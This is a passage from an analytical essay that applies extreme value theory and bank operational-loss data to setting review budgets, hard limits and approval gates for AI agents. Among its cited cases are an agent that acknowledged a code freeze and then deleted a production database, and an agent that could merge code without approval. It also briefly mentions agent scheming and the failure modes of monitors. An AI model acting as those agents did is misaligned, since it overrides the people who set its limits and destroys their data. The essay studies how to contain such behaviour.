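Extreme value methods discard most of the data, so their estimates vary more from one sample to the next. Kellner, Rösch and Scheule (2015) measured this by simulation in *The Role of Model Risk in Extreme Value Theory for Capital Adequacy*. They drew 1,000 values from a Student t distribution, which has fairly heavy tails, and estimated the 99% value at risk both by peaks over threshold and by fitting a Student t distribution to all the values. Over 100,000 repetitions, the peaks-over-threshold estimates were more widely scattered around the true value and included more severe underestimates. The problem was worse with samples of 500.

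That comparison favours the Student t model, because it belongs to the same family as the simulated data. In practice nobody knows the right family. Kellner and colleagues also tested the methods on daily returns from four stock indices, where extreme value methods usually gave the more accurate value at risk. For the S&P 500, losses should exceed the 99% value at risk on 1% of days. They exceeded the generalized Pareto estimate on 1.2% of days and the normal distribution's estimate on 2.4%. Extreme value methods did less well on expected shortfall. A logistic distribution needed the smallest correction in seven of twelve cases, and the generalized Pareto in four.

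Hardy and Saunders defend the methods, accepting that the uncertainty is high but attributing it to the scarcity of extreme events. This argument is persuasive for class B, where a thin-tailed model would probably give a narrow range around a figure that is far too low. Kellner and colleagues propose adding a buffer to the estimate to cover its uncertainty. An organisation with a few dozen losses would need a much larger buffer than their stock-market data suggest, because they based each estimate on 1,000 days of data.

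### Infinite means and pooling

As the first section noted, some published estimates of α for bank losses are below 1. When α is below 1, expected loss and expected shortfall are infinite, but value at risk is still finite. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a single business line with an infinite mean loss makes the whole bank's expected loss infinite, and the same would be true of a single class of agent actions.

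Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin examined the consequences for banks' models in *Infinite-mean models and the LDA for operational risk* (2006). Cirillo and Taleb borrow their phrase "one loss causes ruin problem" for cases where a single loss can use up a bank's required capital or exceed the bank's value.

Pooling also stops working. Suppose ten organisations each face one possible loss and agree to share all ten losses equally. Each now pays more often but pays only a tenth of each loss. By the single-loss approximation, the chance that one organisation's share exceeds a large amount x is about

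10 × P(X > 10x) = 10^(1 − α) × P(X > x)

Pooling cuts this chance by about 37% at α = 1.2 but raises it by about 58% at α = 0.8, because at the lower value the increase in how often payments occur outweighs the reduction in their size.

Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved a stronger result. For independent Pareto losses with α of 1 or less, pooling raises the probability of exceeding every amount above the minimum loss. Value at risk is therefore higher at every level. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* concludes that organisations with such losses would do better to keep their own risks than to share them. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes later extensions to losses with different distributions.

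An organisation might split one agent's work among ten independent agents, each with the same chance of an error as the original and a tenth of the money at stake. By the same arithmetic, the split would make very large total losses more likely if α were 0.8.

The result depends on the infinite mean, and Chen and colleagues prove that pooling cannot be worse at every level when the mean is finite. Real losses have some maximum. If ten pooled losses have the same maximum, one loss can add at most a tenth of it to anyone's share, so a share much larger than that requires several very large losses at once. Pooling still protects against the most extreme outcomes, although it can make moderately large ones more likely.

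### Recovering a finite mean from a maximum loss

Cirillo and Taleb argue that the infinite mean is only apparent, because losses have a maximum. A bank worth $10 billion is ruined once it loses that much, so it cannot lose $15 billion. But if the maximum is far above any recorded loss, the recorded losses will look as if they came from a distribution with an infinite mean.

Their correction starts by choosing a lower bound L and an upper bound H for the loss Y, and then transforms each loss:

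Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

Z is almost equal to Y for losses far below H, but grows without limit as Y approaches H. The analyst can therefore fit a generalized Pareto distribution to Z in the usual way and convert the fitted tail back to Y, which has a finite mean. Cirillo and Taleb call Y's mean the "shadow" mean because it is not immediately visible in the data. Taleb and Cirillo (2015) explain in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* that the method differs from simply cutting the distribution off at H because the transformation is smooth. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the method to pandemics, with the world's population as the upper bound on deaths.

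For class B losses with α = 0.8, the method gives a mean of about $143,000 if H is $10 million and about $419,000 if H is $1 billion. The simple cut-offs in the first section gave $120,000 and $360,000. Doubling H raises the mean by less than a fifth, so an organisation that knows its maximum loss to within a factor of two can use the break-even rule again. Even with the lower mean, the $20 review from the previous section would prevent about $70 of loss per action.

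Deciding whose losses H should cover is harder. Cirillo and Taleb set H to the value of the firm and leave out losses that spread to others. That is reasonable for a bank deciding how much capital it needs to survive, but an agent can also harm customers or other companies. An organisation that sets H to its own value would ignore any harm beyond what it could pay for.

### Assumptions that agents strain

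All these formulas assume that losses are independent, but agents that share a model can easily break this assumption. Suppose class B errors still average ten a year, but all of them come from a fault in the shared model that occurs about once every ten years and causes 100 errors of equal size. The expected loss is still $600,000 a year, but the 1-in-1,000-year loss rises from $21.5 million to about $46 million. This is an example of accumulation, in which one cause produces many losses at once.

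The number of errors can also be heavy-tailed, for instance if an agent repeats a wrong payment thousands of times before anyone stops it. Peters and colleagues give the conditions under which the single-loss approximation then fails. If very large error counts are more likely than very large individual losses, the tail of the yearly total depends on the count and the average loss. Even class A could then cause a disaster, since 200,000 wrong payments of $50 would cost $10 million.

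The methods also assume that the process producing the losses stays the same. Few organisations will run the same model, with the same permissions, for the five years needed to collect 50 class B losses. Böcker and Klüppelberg raise a similar concern about banks, where a record long enough to estimate the largest annual losses would probably span changes in the underlying risk. Re-estimating the loss model frequently helps only partly. Kellner and colleagues re-estimated their models daily, using the previous 1,000 days of data. Between 2007 and 2010, which included the financial crisis, S&P 500 losses still exceeded the generalized Pareto estimate of the 99% value at risk on 3% of days. Testing agents before deployment could provide more recent data, if the errors in tests resemble those in real use.

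A fitted tail can only estimate losses from the kinds of failure already in the record. A list of mistaken payments contains no information about an agent that deletes a company's backups. Suppose such a deletion costs $50 million and happens about once in 200 years. A five-year record would have about a 97.5% chance of containing no such deletion, and the analyst would then estimate a 1-in-1,000-year loss of $21.5 million when the true figure was at least $50 million. More payment records would make the estimate more precise, but it would still leave out the deletion. The organisation can find this kind of loss only by looking at what its agents have permission to do.

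## How much to spend, and when a hard limit does more than review

### Rules for the total budget

An organisation could set its oversight budget at the point where expected loss plus the cost of oversight is lowest. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) uses this rule to decide at which stages a person should check an agent's work. The best schedule of reviews, S, is the one that minimises

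J(S) = L(S) + c(s₁) + … + c(s_K)

L(S) is the expected loss from work that differs from what the person wanted, and c(s_k) is the cost of the review at stage s_k.

In the running example, reviewing every class B action once costs $20,000 and prevents half of the $600,000 expected loss. Suppose the organisation can repeat the review with a new reviewer each time, and each one catches half of the errors that earlier reviewers missed. The second round prevents $150,000, the third $75,000, the fourth $37,500 and the fifth $18,750, which is less than the $20,000 it costs. The organisation should therefore pay for four rounds, or $80,000 a year.

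Another rule keeps the chance of a ruinous loss below a set level. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes an imaginary company, RobotCorp, that must keep the probability of harm without human malice below 1 in 20,000. The company divides this allowance equally between an agent's mistakes and its scheming (deliberate action against the company's wishes). In the running example, a company with $1 million in reserves has about a 4% chance each year of a class B loss larger than its reserves. To get that chance below 1 in 1,000, it would have to prevent about 97.5% of errors, which takes six rounds of review.

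The organisation could instead cap expected shortfall, which here is its average total loss in the worst 1 in 1,000 years. That average is currently $129 million, and five rounds would bring it below $10 million. The table shows how the answers change with the tail index if each round costs $20,000.

| Rule | α = 3 | α = 1.2 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected loss plus oversight cost | 2 rounds, $40,000 | 4 rounds, $80,000 | no limit |
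| Chance of losing over $1 million in a year below 1 in 1,000 | none | 6 rounds, $120,000 | 8 rounds, $160,000 |
| Average loss in the worst 1 in 1,000 years below $10 million | none | 5 rounds, $100,000 | impossible |

At α = 0.8, only the limit on the chance of ruin still gives a usable budget. Expected shortfall is infinite, and halving the number of errors doesn't change that. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* notes that an infinite value is hard to interpret as a capital reserve. *Data and uncertainty in extreme risks* (2017) shows that the problem can arise even if the true α is above 1. For Pareto losses, expected shortfall adjusted for uncertainty about the tail index is infinite however long the record, unless the analyst cuts off the tail.

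The limit on the chance of ruin treats a $1.1 million loss and a $1 billion loss alike. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, adds a "stressed loss", the loss in a severe but plausible scenario, which doesn't require a probability estimate. An organisation that can't estimate α can still ask whether it would survive losing $50 million if its backups were deleted.

### Where to spend the next dollar

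Each rule also determines how to divide the budget. If a dollar spent on one class of action reduces the chance of ruin more than a dollar spent on another, then moving money to the first class reduces that chance at no extra cost. The organisation should keep moving money until the last dollar in every class it funds achieves the same reduction. The same argument works for the other rules, so the value of the next dollar is

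error rate × detection rate × w ÷ cost of a review

Under the expected-loss rule, the weight w is the mean loss. Under a limit on the chance of ruin, it is the probability that an error causes a loss above the ruinous amount. Under a cap on expected shortfall, it is the average amount by which a loss exceeds the value at risk, counting smaller losses as zero. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) reaches a similar principle by analogy with radio engineering, where a transmitter gives more power to the channels that can make better use of it. It recommends concentrating review where it improves results most, which may not be where most of the work is.

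Class A errors cost $50 each, so they have zero weight under both tail rules, and class A actions get no review unless one fault could cause many errors at once. The rules differ more within class B. Suppose half of class B actions are payments that can lose at most $100,000, and the other half are deletions with no maximum loss. Under the expected-loss rule, reviewing a deletion is worth about twice as much as reviewing a payment. A company concerned only about a single loss above $1 million would spend its entire class B review budget on deletions.

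### What review and hard limits each change

Review makes harmful errors less frequent. If reviewers catch a share d of class B errors of every size, the single-loss approximation gives

new value at risk = (1 − d)^(1/α) × old value at risk

At α = 1.2, catching half the errors reduces the 1-in-1,000-year loss by about 44%, from $21.5 million to $12.1 million. Reducing it by 90% would require catching about 94% of errors.

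The effect of review on the largest losses depends heavily on which errors reviewers catch. If they stop half of all errors but only 10% of those above $1 million, the 1-in-1,000-year loss falls by 8%. If they stop 90% of those large errors, it falls by 85%. A detection rate measured mostly on small errors is therefore weak evidence of how much review reduces the largest losses.

A hard limit makes the largest losses smaller. With a limit of c on each action, the mean class B loss is

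E[min(X, c)] = x_m + x_m/(α − 1) × [1 − (x_m/c)^(α − 1)]

This formula counts any loss that would have exceeded the limit as a loss equal to it.

| Hard limit per action | Mean loss per error, α = 1.2 | Mean loss per error, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| none | $60,000 | infinite |
| $100 million | $52,000 | $275,000 |
| $1 million | $40,000 | $86,000 |
| $100,000 | $28,000 | $39,000 |

The limit also makes the estimated mean loss much less sensitive to α. With a $100,000 limit, the estimates for α = 0.8 and α = 1.2 differ by a factor of only 1.4.

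A hard limit is far better than review at reducing the tail, but review can still reduce expected loss more. At α = 1.2, one round of review lowers expected loss by $300,000 a year, compared with about $200,000 for a $1 million limit.

| Control on class B, α = 1.2 | Expected loss per year | 1-in-1,000-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $600,000 | $21.5 million |
| One round of review | $300,000 | $12.1 million |
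| $1 million limit per action | $400,000 | about $2 million |
| Both | $200,000 | about $1.7 million |

At α = 0.8, one round of review reduces the 1-in-1,000-year loss from $1 billion to about $420 million, while the $1 million limit reduces it to about $4 million.

Removing a permission goes further than setting a limit because it eliminates that kind of error. An agent without access to the backups cannot delete them. But the organisation loses the useful work that the permission allowed. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the same trade-off for limits and recommends the tightest restrictions that still let the agent do its job. In the example, the reduction in expected loss justifies a $1 million limit if the work it prevents is worth less than $200,000 a year.

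Some harms are hard to limit in dollars. An organisation can cap payments directly, but for deletions it has to cap something else, such as the number of records, and estimate what they are worth. If a small file turns out to be essential, the loss could be far larger than the organisation meant to allow.

### Limits for the whole fleet

A limit on each action does not limit the total loss. If class B errors are independent, a $100,000 limit per action reduces the chance of losing more than $1 million in a year to below 1 in 100,000 at α = 1.2, and to about 1 in 1,000 at α = 0.8. But a single fault that caused 100 errors could still cost $10 million.

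*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) tests a shared limit on agents' orders. In its example, fifty agents can each place supplier orders of up to $50,000, and the company will tolerate $250,000 of exposure over a trading day. Checking each order separately let total exposure reach 2.4 times that limit. A shared ledger kept the total within the limit by counting every order against it and refusing any that would push the total over.

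*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) likewise recommends limits on total exposure, including across agents that share a model. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), when one agent delegates work to another, the amount used by earlier agents in the chain counts against the new agent's limit, so delegating a task does not create a new allowance.

### A proof that only prevention works

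Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that monitoring cannot control irreversible harm at all. Both work at the Federal Reserve, but they write in a personal capacity and describe the paper as preliminary. They adapt a formula that banks use for loans:

expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

If an agent takes T consequential steps, each with a chance h of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful step is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the share that nobody detects and reverses in time. Blast radius is how much the action can reach, such as the number of accounts or the amount of money. Multiplying the averages of probability, severity and blast radius can understate expected harm, because an attack on the agent may increase all three at once. In one simulation with illustrative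 numbers, the product of the averages was $838 per session, but the true expected loss was $1,775.

Their main theorem concerns an organisation that wants to keep expected shortfall below a set amount. It has three controls, which are review, reversal of harm after the fact, and prevention. Prevention means making the harmful action impossible, for example with a removed permission or a limit on order size. The proof has three steps:

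1. Assume that review and reversal work perfectly on every recoverable loss, so that those losses fall to zero.
2. Assume that neither has any effect on irreversible catastrophes, which each cost at least θ and occur in a share p of sessions.
3. Average the loss over the worst 1 − τ of sessions. If catastrophes are rarer than that, they all fall within this group, so the average is at least θ × p/(1 − τ).

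In the example, θ is $50,000, p is about 0.6% and τ is 99%, so expected shortfall is at least $29,700. The organisation will accept an expected shortfall of only $2,500, so it cannot meet its target however much it spends on review and reversal.

### Can review stop an irreversible action?

The proof depends on its second step. If a person must approve a payment before the agent sends it, review can prevent an irreversible loss. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review blocks a share q of catastrophic actions, the minimum is multiplied by 1 − q and review can partly replace prevention. They call their result a claim about how a particular system is built, "not a universal law".

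The definition of prevention also includes confirmation steps and settlement delays, because these create time between a request and its irreversible effect. Under this definition, the theorem shows that monitoring and repair after an action can't control irreversible harm. That is true but less surprising than the claim that only prevention works, and it isn't an argument against requiring approval before the action.

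In the simulation behind the theorem, catastrophes alone produced an expected shortfall of about $148,000, so review would have to block more than 98% of them to meet the $2,500 target. In a separate simulation, Nagaraj and Lee assumed reviewers would block 90% of the harmful actions they examined. About 660 catastrophes per million sessions still got through because reviewers could not examine everything.

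Approval works only if the agent cannot act without it. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) distinguishes approvals that can pause an action from those that merely record it. *Guarded Commits* (2026) describes how the two can be confused when a person reviews a code change in one place but the agent holds the credential to merge it in another, so the agent can merge it without approval. A log entry recording that someone approved also doesn't identify which version they saw. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) therefore ties each approval to the exact command and makes the approval expire. Instructing the agent is not enough. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes an agent that acknowledged a code freeze and then deleted a production database.

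### The floor under a fleet that shares a model

Nagaraj and Lee prove a second result about the average loss per agent in a large fleet. Suppose a fault in the shared model occurs with probability p and costs M per agent, while each agent's other losses are independent and average μ. As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall of the average approaches

M × p/(1 − τ) + μ

The independent losses average out but the shared one does not, so adding more agents does not reduce the limit. With M = 1, p = 3%, τ = 95% and μ = 0.15, the limit is 0.75, about four times the expected loss of 0.18.

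The recommendation is prevention, or exposing a smaller share of the fleet to the common fault. Moving half the agents to a different model may help less than this suggests, because the new model will have faults of its own. In the earlier example of a shared fault that causes 100 class B errors once a decade, splitting the fleet between two unrelated models would halve the errors per fault to 50 but double the number of faults. The 1-in-1,000-year loss would fall only from about $46 million to about $41 million. At α = 0.8, the loss would instead rise by about 19%.

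Shared weaknesses also limit repeated review. If N monitors each have an error variance of σ², and the correlation between their errors is r, the variance of their average is

σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N)

At r = 0.3, ten monitors reduce the variance by 63%, and no number of monitors can reduce it by more than 70%. In the running example, each new reviewer is assumed to catch half of what the others missed. If reviewers tend to overlook the same errors, four or six rounds of review will achieve much less.

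### Does an infinite expected loss justify any spending?

At α = 0.8, the expected-loss rule sets no limit on spending. Economists have debated the same problem in climate policy. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argues that data cannot remove all uncertainty about how a rare catastrophe works, and that the remaining uncertainty makes the tail of predicted losses heavier. Under Weitzman's "dismal theorem", expected loss can then be infinite, which seems to justify spending any amount to reduce the risk.

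An organisation with few recorded losses may be unsure of the tail index α. If it gives even a 1% probability to α = 0.8 and the other 99% to α = 1.2, its expected loss is infinite.

The economist William Nordhaus replied that an infinite expected loss requires unlimited exposure as well as a heavy tail. He also argued that the theorem has absurd consequences. According to Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, he showed that it would justify spending $10 trillion to avoid a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike, while spending on tracking dangerous asteroids was actually perhaps $4 million a year. People therefore do not behave as the theorem implies, but they could be spending too little.

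The point about exposure is stronger, and Taleb and Cirillo rely on it too. If no class B loss can exceed $1 billion, the mean loss is about $55,000 at α = 1.2 and $460,000 at α = 0.8. With that cap, a 1% chance that α is 0.8 raises the estimated mean by about 7%, and the organisation should still pay for four rounds of review. Even if α were known to be 0.8, it should stop at seven rounds, which cost $140,000 a year, because each round prevents half as much loss as the one before.

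Weitzman's practical conclusion was also milder than a call for unlimited spending. *Where Marty Weitzman Went Wrong*, a critique by Devanney, quotes a passage warning that a cost-benefit estimate might be "arbitrarily inaccurate", depending on the assumed damages and where the analyst cuts off the tail. That warning applies to an organisation that doesn't know its maximum loss. But an organisation can impose a maximum itself, which climate policy mostly can't. A hard limit makes the mean loss finite, so the expected-loss rule gives a definite answer.

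### Losses that fall on outsiders

A company with $1 million in reserves cannot cover a $20 million loss. If it counts only its own possible losses, its mean class B loss is about $40,000, the same as with a $1 million hard limit. The true mean is $60,000, so customers, creditors or other companies bear a third of the expected harm. If α is 0.8 and the largest possible loss is $1 billion, they bear about 80%. In that case the company would pay for five rounds of review, although seven would be worthwhile if it counted everyone's losses.

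Nagaraj and Lee find a similar gap when a failure can spread between companies. In their model, each company spends on prevention only to reduce its own losses, and it underspends more when it can pass more harm on to others. A voluntary agreement would not solve this, because each company's best choice is the same whatever the others do. They propose a compulsory minimum that is higher for companies whose failures spread further. The model leaves out lawsuits and contracts, which can make a company pay for some of the harm it causes, but only up to what it and its insurers can pay.

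### How organisations divide actions into tiers

Published guidance usually sorts actions by impact and reversibility. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends that agents take low-risk, reversible actions alone, notify an operator of medium-risk ones, and wait for approval before any that are high-risk or irreversible. A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces these tiers. If no reviewer responds in time, the request goes to someone else or the system falls back to a safe default. AWS sells the products it recommends for this.

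*Containing the Autonomous Operator*, which concerns agents that manage computing infrastructure, also varies its controls by environment. An agent can change things freely in development but needs approval in production. Deletions need approval in development, and the system blocks them in production. The system also limits each agent's spending and the number of changes it can make in a given period.

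That outright refusal is an important addition to the AWS tiers, which would send both a $10,000 irreversible payment and a $10 million one to a reviewer. If the reviewer misses half the errors, half the $10 million mistakes will go through. The organisation could instead approve payments up to an amount it can afford to lose and remove the agent's ability to make larger ones.

Tiers also depend on people agreeing about which actions are dangerous. Turan had reviewers label 125 agent actions and found only moderate agreement, 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Sorting actions by the largest loss the agent's permissions allow would rely less on reviewers' judgement, at least for payments and other actions with a known maximum loss.

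## What bank records show about the largest operational losses

The running example takes its tail index of 1.2 from outside the field of AI agents. Bank records are the best place to check it because banks hold the longest systematic record of operational losses. These are losses from failed processes, people and systems, or from outside events such as fraud. They include losses from payments to the wrong account, crashed trading systems and fines for misleading customers, but not from bad loans.

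Much of the record exists because supervisors asked for it. The Basel Committee, where national bank supervisors agree on common standards, ran three international collections of loss data. The first covered 30 banks and the second, in 2002, covered 89. *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) describes the third and largest, in which 119 banks submitted data, usually for at least three years.

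### How banks record losses

For each loss, a bank reported the amount, any money it recovered, and the dates when the loss occurred and when the bank discovered it. It also assigned the loss to one of eight business lines, such as retail banking, and one of seven types of event, such as external fraud. If several transactions shared a reference number, the committee counted them as one event. An organisation comparing its agents' losses with those of banks should do the same, counting a thousand wrong payments from one fault as one large loss.

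Most banks record a loss only if it exceeds a minimum, which varies from bank to bank. All 18 Japanese banks used a minimum below €1,000, while most North American banks used one between €5,000 and €10,000. Partly as a result, losses under €20,000 made up 75% of the recorded total at the typical Japanese bank and 8% at the typical North American bank.

*Modelling Operational Risk using Extreme Value and Skew t copulas* (Garzon Rozo, Crook and Moreira, 2017) points out that small losses are missing from the data when banks record only losses above a minimum size. An analyst who ignores this will underestimate how many losses occur and overestimate their average size. The missing data matter less for estimating the tail, because extreme value methods exclude small losses anyway.

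### How much the largest losses contribute

The 119 banks reported 10.6 million losses worth €59.6 billion.

| Size of loss | Number of losses | Share of losses | Share of total amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €20,000 | 10.4 million | 98.4% | 10% |
| €20,000 or more | 171,882 | 1.6% | 90% |
| The 20 largest alone | 20 | 0.0002% | 29.5% |

The 20 largest averaged €880 million each, while the losses under €20,000 averaged about €570.

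These figures also allow a rough check on the tail index, α. The 20 largest losses made up about 33% of the total lost in events of €20,000 or more. If those losses followed a pure Pareto distribution, that share would typically be about 0.2% at α = 3, 13% at α = 1.2, a third at α = 1 and two-thirds at α = 0.8. The actual share therefore suggests a tail index of about 1, the boundary between a finite and an infinite mean. The check is rough because it treats 119 very different banks as one.

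Errors in processing and managing transactions were the most common type of loss, at 31% of losses of €20,000 or more. Failures in dealings with clients, which include mis-selling and breaches of duty, were only 18% of losses but 52% of the money lost, because a few banks had enormous losses of this type. At the typical bank, processing errors cost more than failures in dealings with clients.

A few events can also greatly change how losses are distributed from one data collection to the next. Damage to physical assets made up 29% of the total loss amount in the 2002 exercise, which covered the year of the September 11 attacks, and 1% in 2008. Corporate finance's share rose from 2% to 28%, largely because of a few losses connected with accounting fraud at clients of North American banks. A bank that had set its priorities from the 2002 figures would have focused too much on physical damage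 and too little on corporate finance.

### Estimates of the tail index

The best-known estimates come from *The Modelling of Operational Risk* (Moscadelli, 2004), which analysed more than 47,000 losses from the 89 banks in the 2002 exercise. Moscadelli pooled the banks' losses, separated them by business line and fitted the tail of each line with the peaks-over-threshold method, which described the largest losses better than the conventional distributions insurers use. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* confirms that six of the eight estimates of α were below 1, which implies an infinite mean. Only two of the six were significantly below 1 at the 95% confidence level, so the data for the other four were also consistent with a finite mean.

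De Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan (2007), in *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques*, separately analysed six banks from the same exercise whose records seemed fairly complete. They first fitted nine standard distributions to all of each bank's losses above €10,000. The generalized Pareto distribution often fitted well, but it gave a tail index close to 1 at most of the banks. They then applied the Hill estimator to only the largest losses, correcting for its tendency to make tails look too heavy in small samples. After this correction, every bank's α was above 1.

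The table shows these estimates, along with the 1-in-1,000-year loss that each would imply for class B in the running example.

| Losses analysed | Method | Tail index α | Class B 1-in-1,000-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 banks pooled, by business line | Peaks over threshold | 0.7 to 1.2 | $5.2 billion to $21.5 million |
| Six banks, one at a time | Generalized Pareto fitted to all losses | 0.78 to 1.15 | $1.3 billion to $30 million |
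| Six banks, one at a time | Corrected Hill estimator | 1.16 to 2.0 | $27 million to $1 million |
| Six banks pooled | Corrected Hill estimator | 1.47 | $5.3 million |

Dutta and Perry (2006), in *A Tale of Tails*, compared a wider set of models using US banks' loss data collected in 2004. Models that fitted a bank's losses acceptably could still give very different capital requirements for that bank. Dutta and Perry preferred the g-and-h distribution, which has separate parameters for skewness and tail weight, because it fitted the data and gave reasonable capital requirements across the banks.

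Small differences in α near 1 can determine whether a risk measure is finite. In *A multivariate piecing-together approach with an application to operational loss data* (2012), two series of real losses had tail indices of about 1.22 and 0.98, so expected shortfall was finite for the first and infinite for the second. When expected shortfall is infinite, Moscadelli suggested using the median shortfall, the median of the losses beyond the value at risk. It is always finite, and for a Pareto tail it equals the value at risk multiplied by 2^(1/α). For class B that gives about $38 million at α = 1.2 and $2.4 billion at α = 0.8. But the median shortfall ignores how bad the worst half of those losses are, which is what an organisation most needs to know if one of them could ruin it.

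### Whether the infinite means are real

Pooling losses from several banks seems to explain much less of the disagreement between estimates of α than the choice of estimator does. Pooling can have an effect: if one bank's losses run up to €1 million and another's up to €1 billion, the combined record can look heavier-tailed than either bank's own. But de Fontnouvelle and colleagues found values of α near or below 1 in single banks before they corrected for small samples. With the correction, pooling their six banks gave 1.47, in the middle of the range for individual banks.

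They had two reasons for preferring the corrected estimates. The stronger one is that the uncorrected Hill estimator is known to overstate how heavy the tail is in small samples. They also considered a tail index of 1 or below implausible, since it makes the expected loss infinite and could require more capital for operational risk than large banks then held for all risks together, but this reason is weak because banks may have held too little. The correction is fairly stable for most individual banks, but for the pooled sample the tail index α rises from about 1.5 to 3.3 if the calculation uses only a quarter as many large losses.

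Legal settlements explain part of the heavy tail. In the uncorrected fits by type of event, client-related losses had the heaviest tails, with indices between about 0.7 and 0.8 at the three banks with enough data. But the tail would still be heavy without the settlements. Processing errors, which are closer to the mistakes an agent might make, had indices from 0.7 to 1.4 across the six banks, with four of the six between 1.0 and 1.1. Losses from employment practices and workplace safety had much thinner tails.

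The data cannot rule out a thin tail. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues had one year of losses from each of six banks, and a test that allows for thin tails did not reject a thin tail at any of them. Assuming a Pareto tail, the median bank needed capital of 0.47% of its assets to cover a 1-in-1,000-year loss, compared with 0.07% assuming a lognormal distribution, which has a thinner tail. In a comment published with the paper, the consultant Andrew Kuritzkes showed that, for otherwise identical banks, the corrected estimates imply 1-in-1,000-year losses ranging from $208 million to $4.3 billion.

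Some omissions from the records make extreme losses look rarer than they are. The economist Darrell Duffie noted in the same discussion that only surviving firms report their losses, so the record cannot contain a loss larger than a firm's capital. Most of the 2008 data also stop by March of that year, before the worst of the financial crisis.

Bank managers seem to expect a much thinner tail than the loss records suggest. In the 2008 exercise, 65 banks also submitted scenarios, which are estimates of how often losses of a given size might occur. The typical bank expected a loss above €88 million once in 100 years and one above €194 million once in 1,000 years. Those two figures imply a tail index of about 2.9, whereas every estimate in the table based on actual losses is 2 or lower. The 2.9 is crude because the two figures are separate medians across banks. An organisation that asks its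 staff to estimate the worst harm an agent could cause may also get answers that are too low.

On balance, the evidence supports a tail index near 1 for bank losses in general, but it is not enough to tell whether the index is above or below 1. The running example's value of 1.2 is plausible and not extreme.

### Losses at banks that invest in AI

These records predate modern AI. In *AI and Operational Losses*, McLemore and Mihov (2025) address AI more directly by asking whether banks that invest more in it lose more. They used confidential reports to the Federal Reserve from 36 large US banking groups, which held about 82% of the industry's assets. The reports cover 259,408 losses of at least $20,000 each between 2010 and 2018. They measured AI investment by the share of a bank's employees whose job titles, job descriptions, patents or publications showed AI skills.

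Banks with a larger share of AI-skilled staff had higher operational losses relative to their size. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 24% higher quarterly losses, or about $12 million for the median bank. McLemore and Mihov also counted severe losses, defined as those in the top 10%, 5% or 1% of all losses when measured relative to the bank's assets. The same increase in AI-skilled staff was associated with 22% to 30% more of these losses.

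That is roughly in line with the rise in total losses, so it does not show that the tail index was lower at these banks. Most of these severe losses were not close to ruinous. Even the top 1% averaged 0.012% of a bank's assets, about $21 million for the median bank.

A bank with heavy losses might hire AI specialists in response, or some third factor could cause both the losses and the hiring. To address this, McLemore and Mihov looked at how many of each bank's science and engineering staff in 2010 came from universities that were already strong in AI research. Banks with such ties could hire AI specialists more easily later, and the ties should not affect losses in any other way. The link between AI and total losses remained when they used only this variation, and when they controlled for the universities' strength in computer science and the bank's past losses. They also found no sign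 that losses had been rising before banks invested in AI.

This makes a causal effect on total losses more plausible, but the estimates for severe losses don't use the university ties, so they show only an association. Banks with better technology might also detect and record more losses, which would look like an increase even if losses hadn't risen. With only 36 banks, a few unusual ones can influence the result. None of the data link a loss to a particular AI system.

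The increase in losses came from external fraud, client-related failures and system failures. Processing errors, which would include most mistaken payments by an agent, showed no statistically significant increase. The data end in 2018, before banks had agents based on language models, so the finding concerns earlier AI, such as credit models and fraud detection.

The increase in losses appeared about a year after the investment and then faded, which suggests that much of it came from the difficulty of introducing new systems. The increase was also smaller at banks with strong risk management, although that comparison covers only 17 banks and uses their 2013 ratings for later years through 2018.

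### Borrowing a distribution for agents

Nobody yet has a record of losses caused by AI agents that is comparable to these bank records. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes starting with a "lookalike" distribution from a better-documented process that resembles the AI one, and revising it as data arrive.

Perrier describes two versions. In the simpler one, the analyst assumes that the AI system performs just like the system it replaces, then re-estimates the distribution from the AI system's own results and tests whether its form still fits. The other version adds a small chance of an extreme failure:

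P(X ≤ x) = (1 − ε) × F(x) + ε × G(x)

Here F is the borrowed distribution, G is a heavy-tailed one such as the generalized Pareto, and ε is the probability that a result comes from G. Perrier gives the example of a warehouse where AI-driven robots replace older machines. F comes from the old machines' records. Experts choose ε and the shape of G, and analysts adjust both as they see how often extreme failures occur.

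The method is useful because an organisation has to state its assumptions to use it, and it is better than assuming that no recorded losses means no risk. But new data will correct the ordinary part of the distribution long before they correct the tail. If experts set ε at one in 1,000 for class B errors, the organisation would expect one extreme failure a century. Decades without one would give it little reason to prefer an estimate ten times smaller, so for planning purposes the tail will still depend on the experts' choice.

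Bank records could inform that choice, but they support a very wide range of estimates. Across those in the earlier table, the 1-in-1,000-year loss for class B runs from $1 million to $5.2 billion. An organisation that takes α from bank data should therefore test its plans against several values. It should base the scale of the losses on something else, such as what its agents have permission to do. A bank's largest losses include settlements over years of business with corporate clients, and an agent that issues refunds has no comparable way to lose that much.

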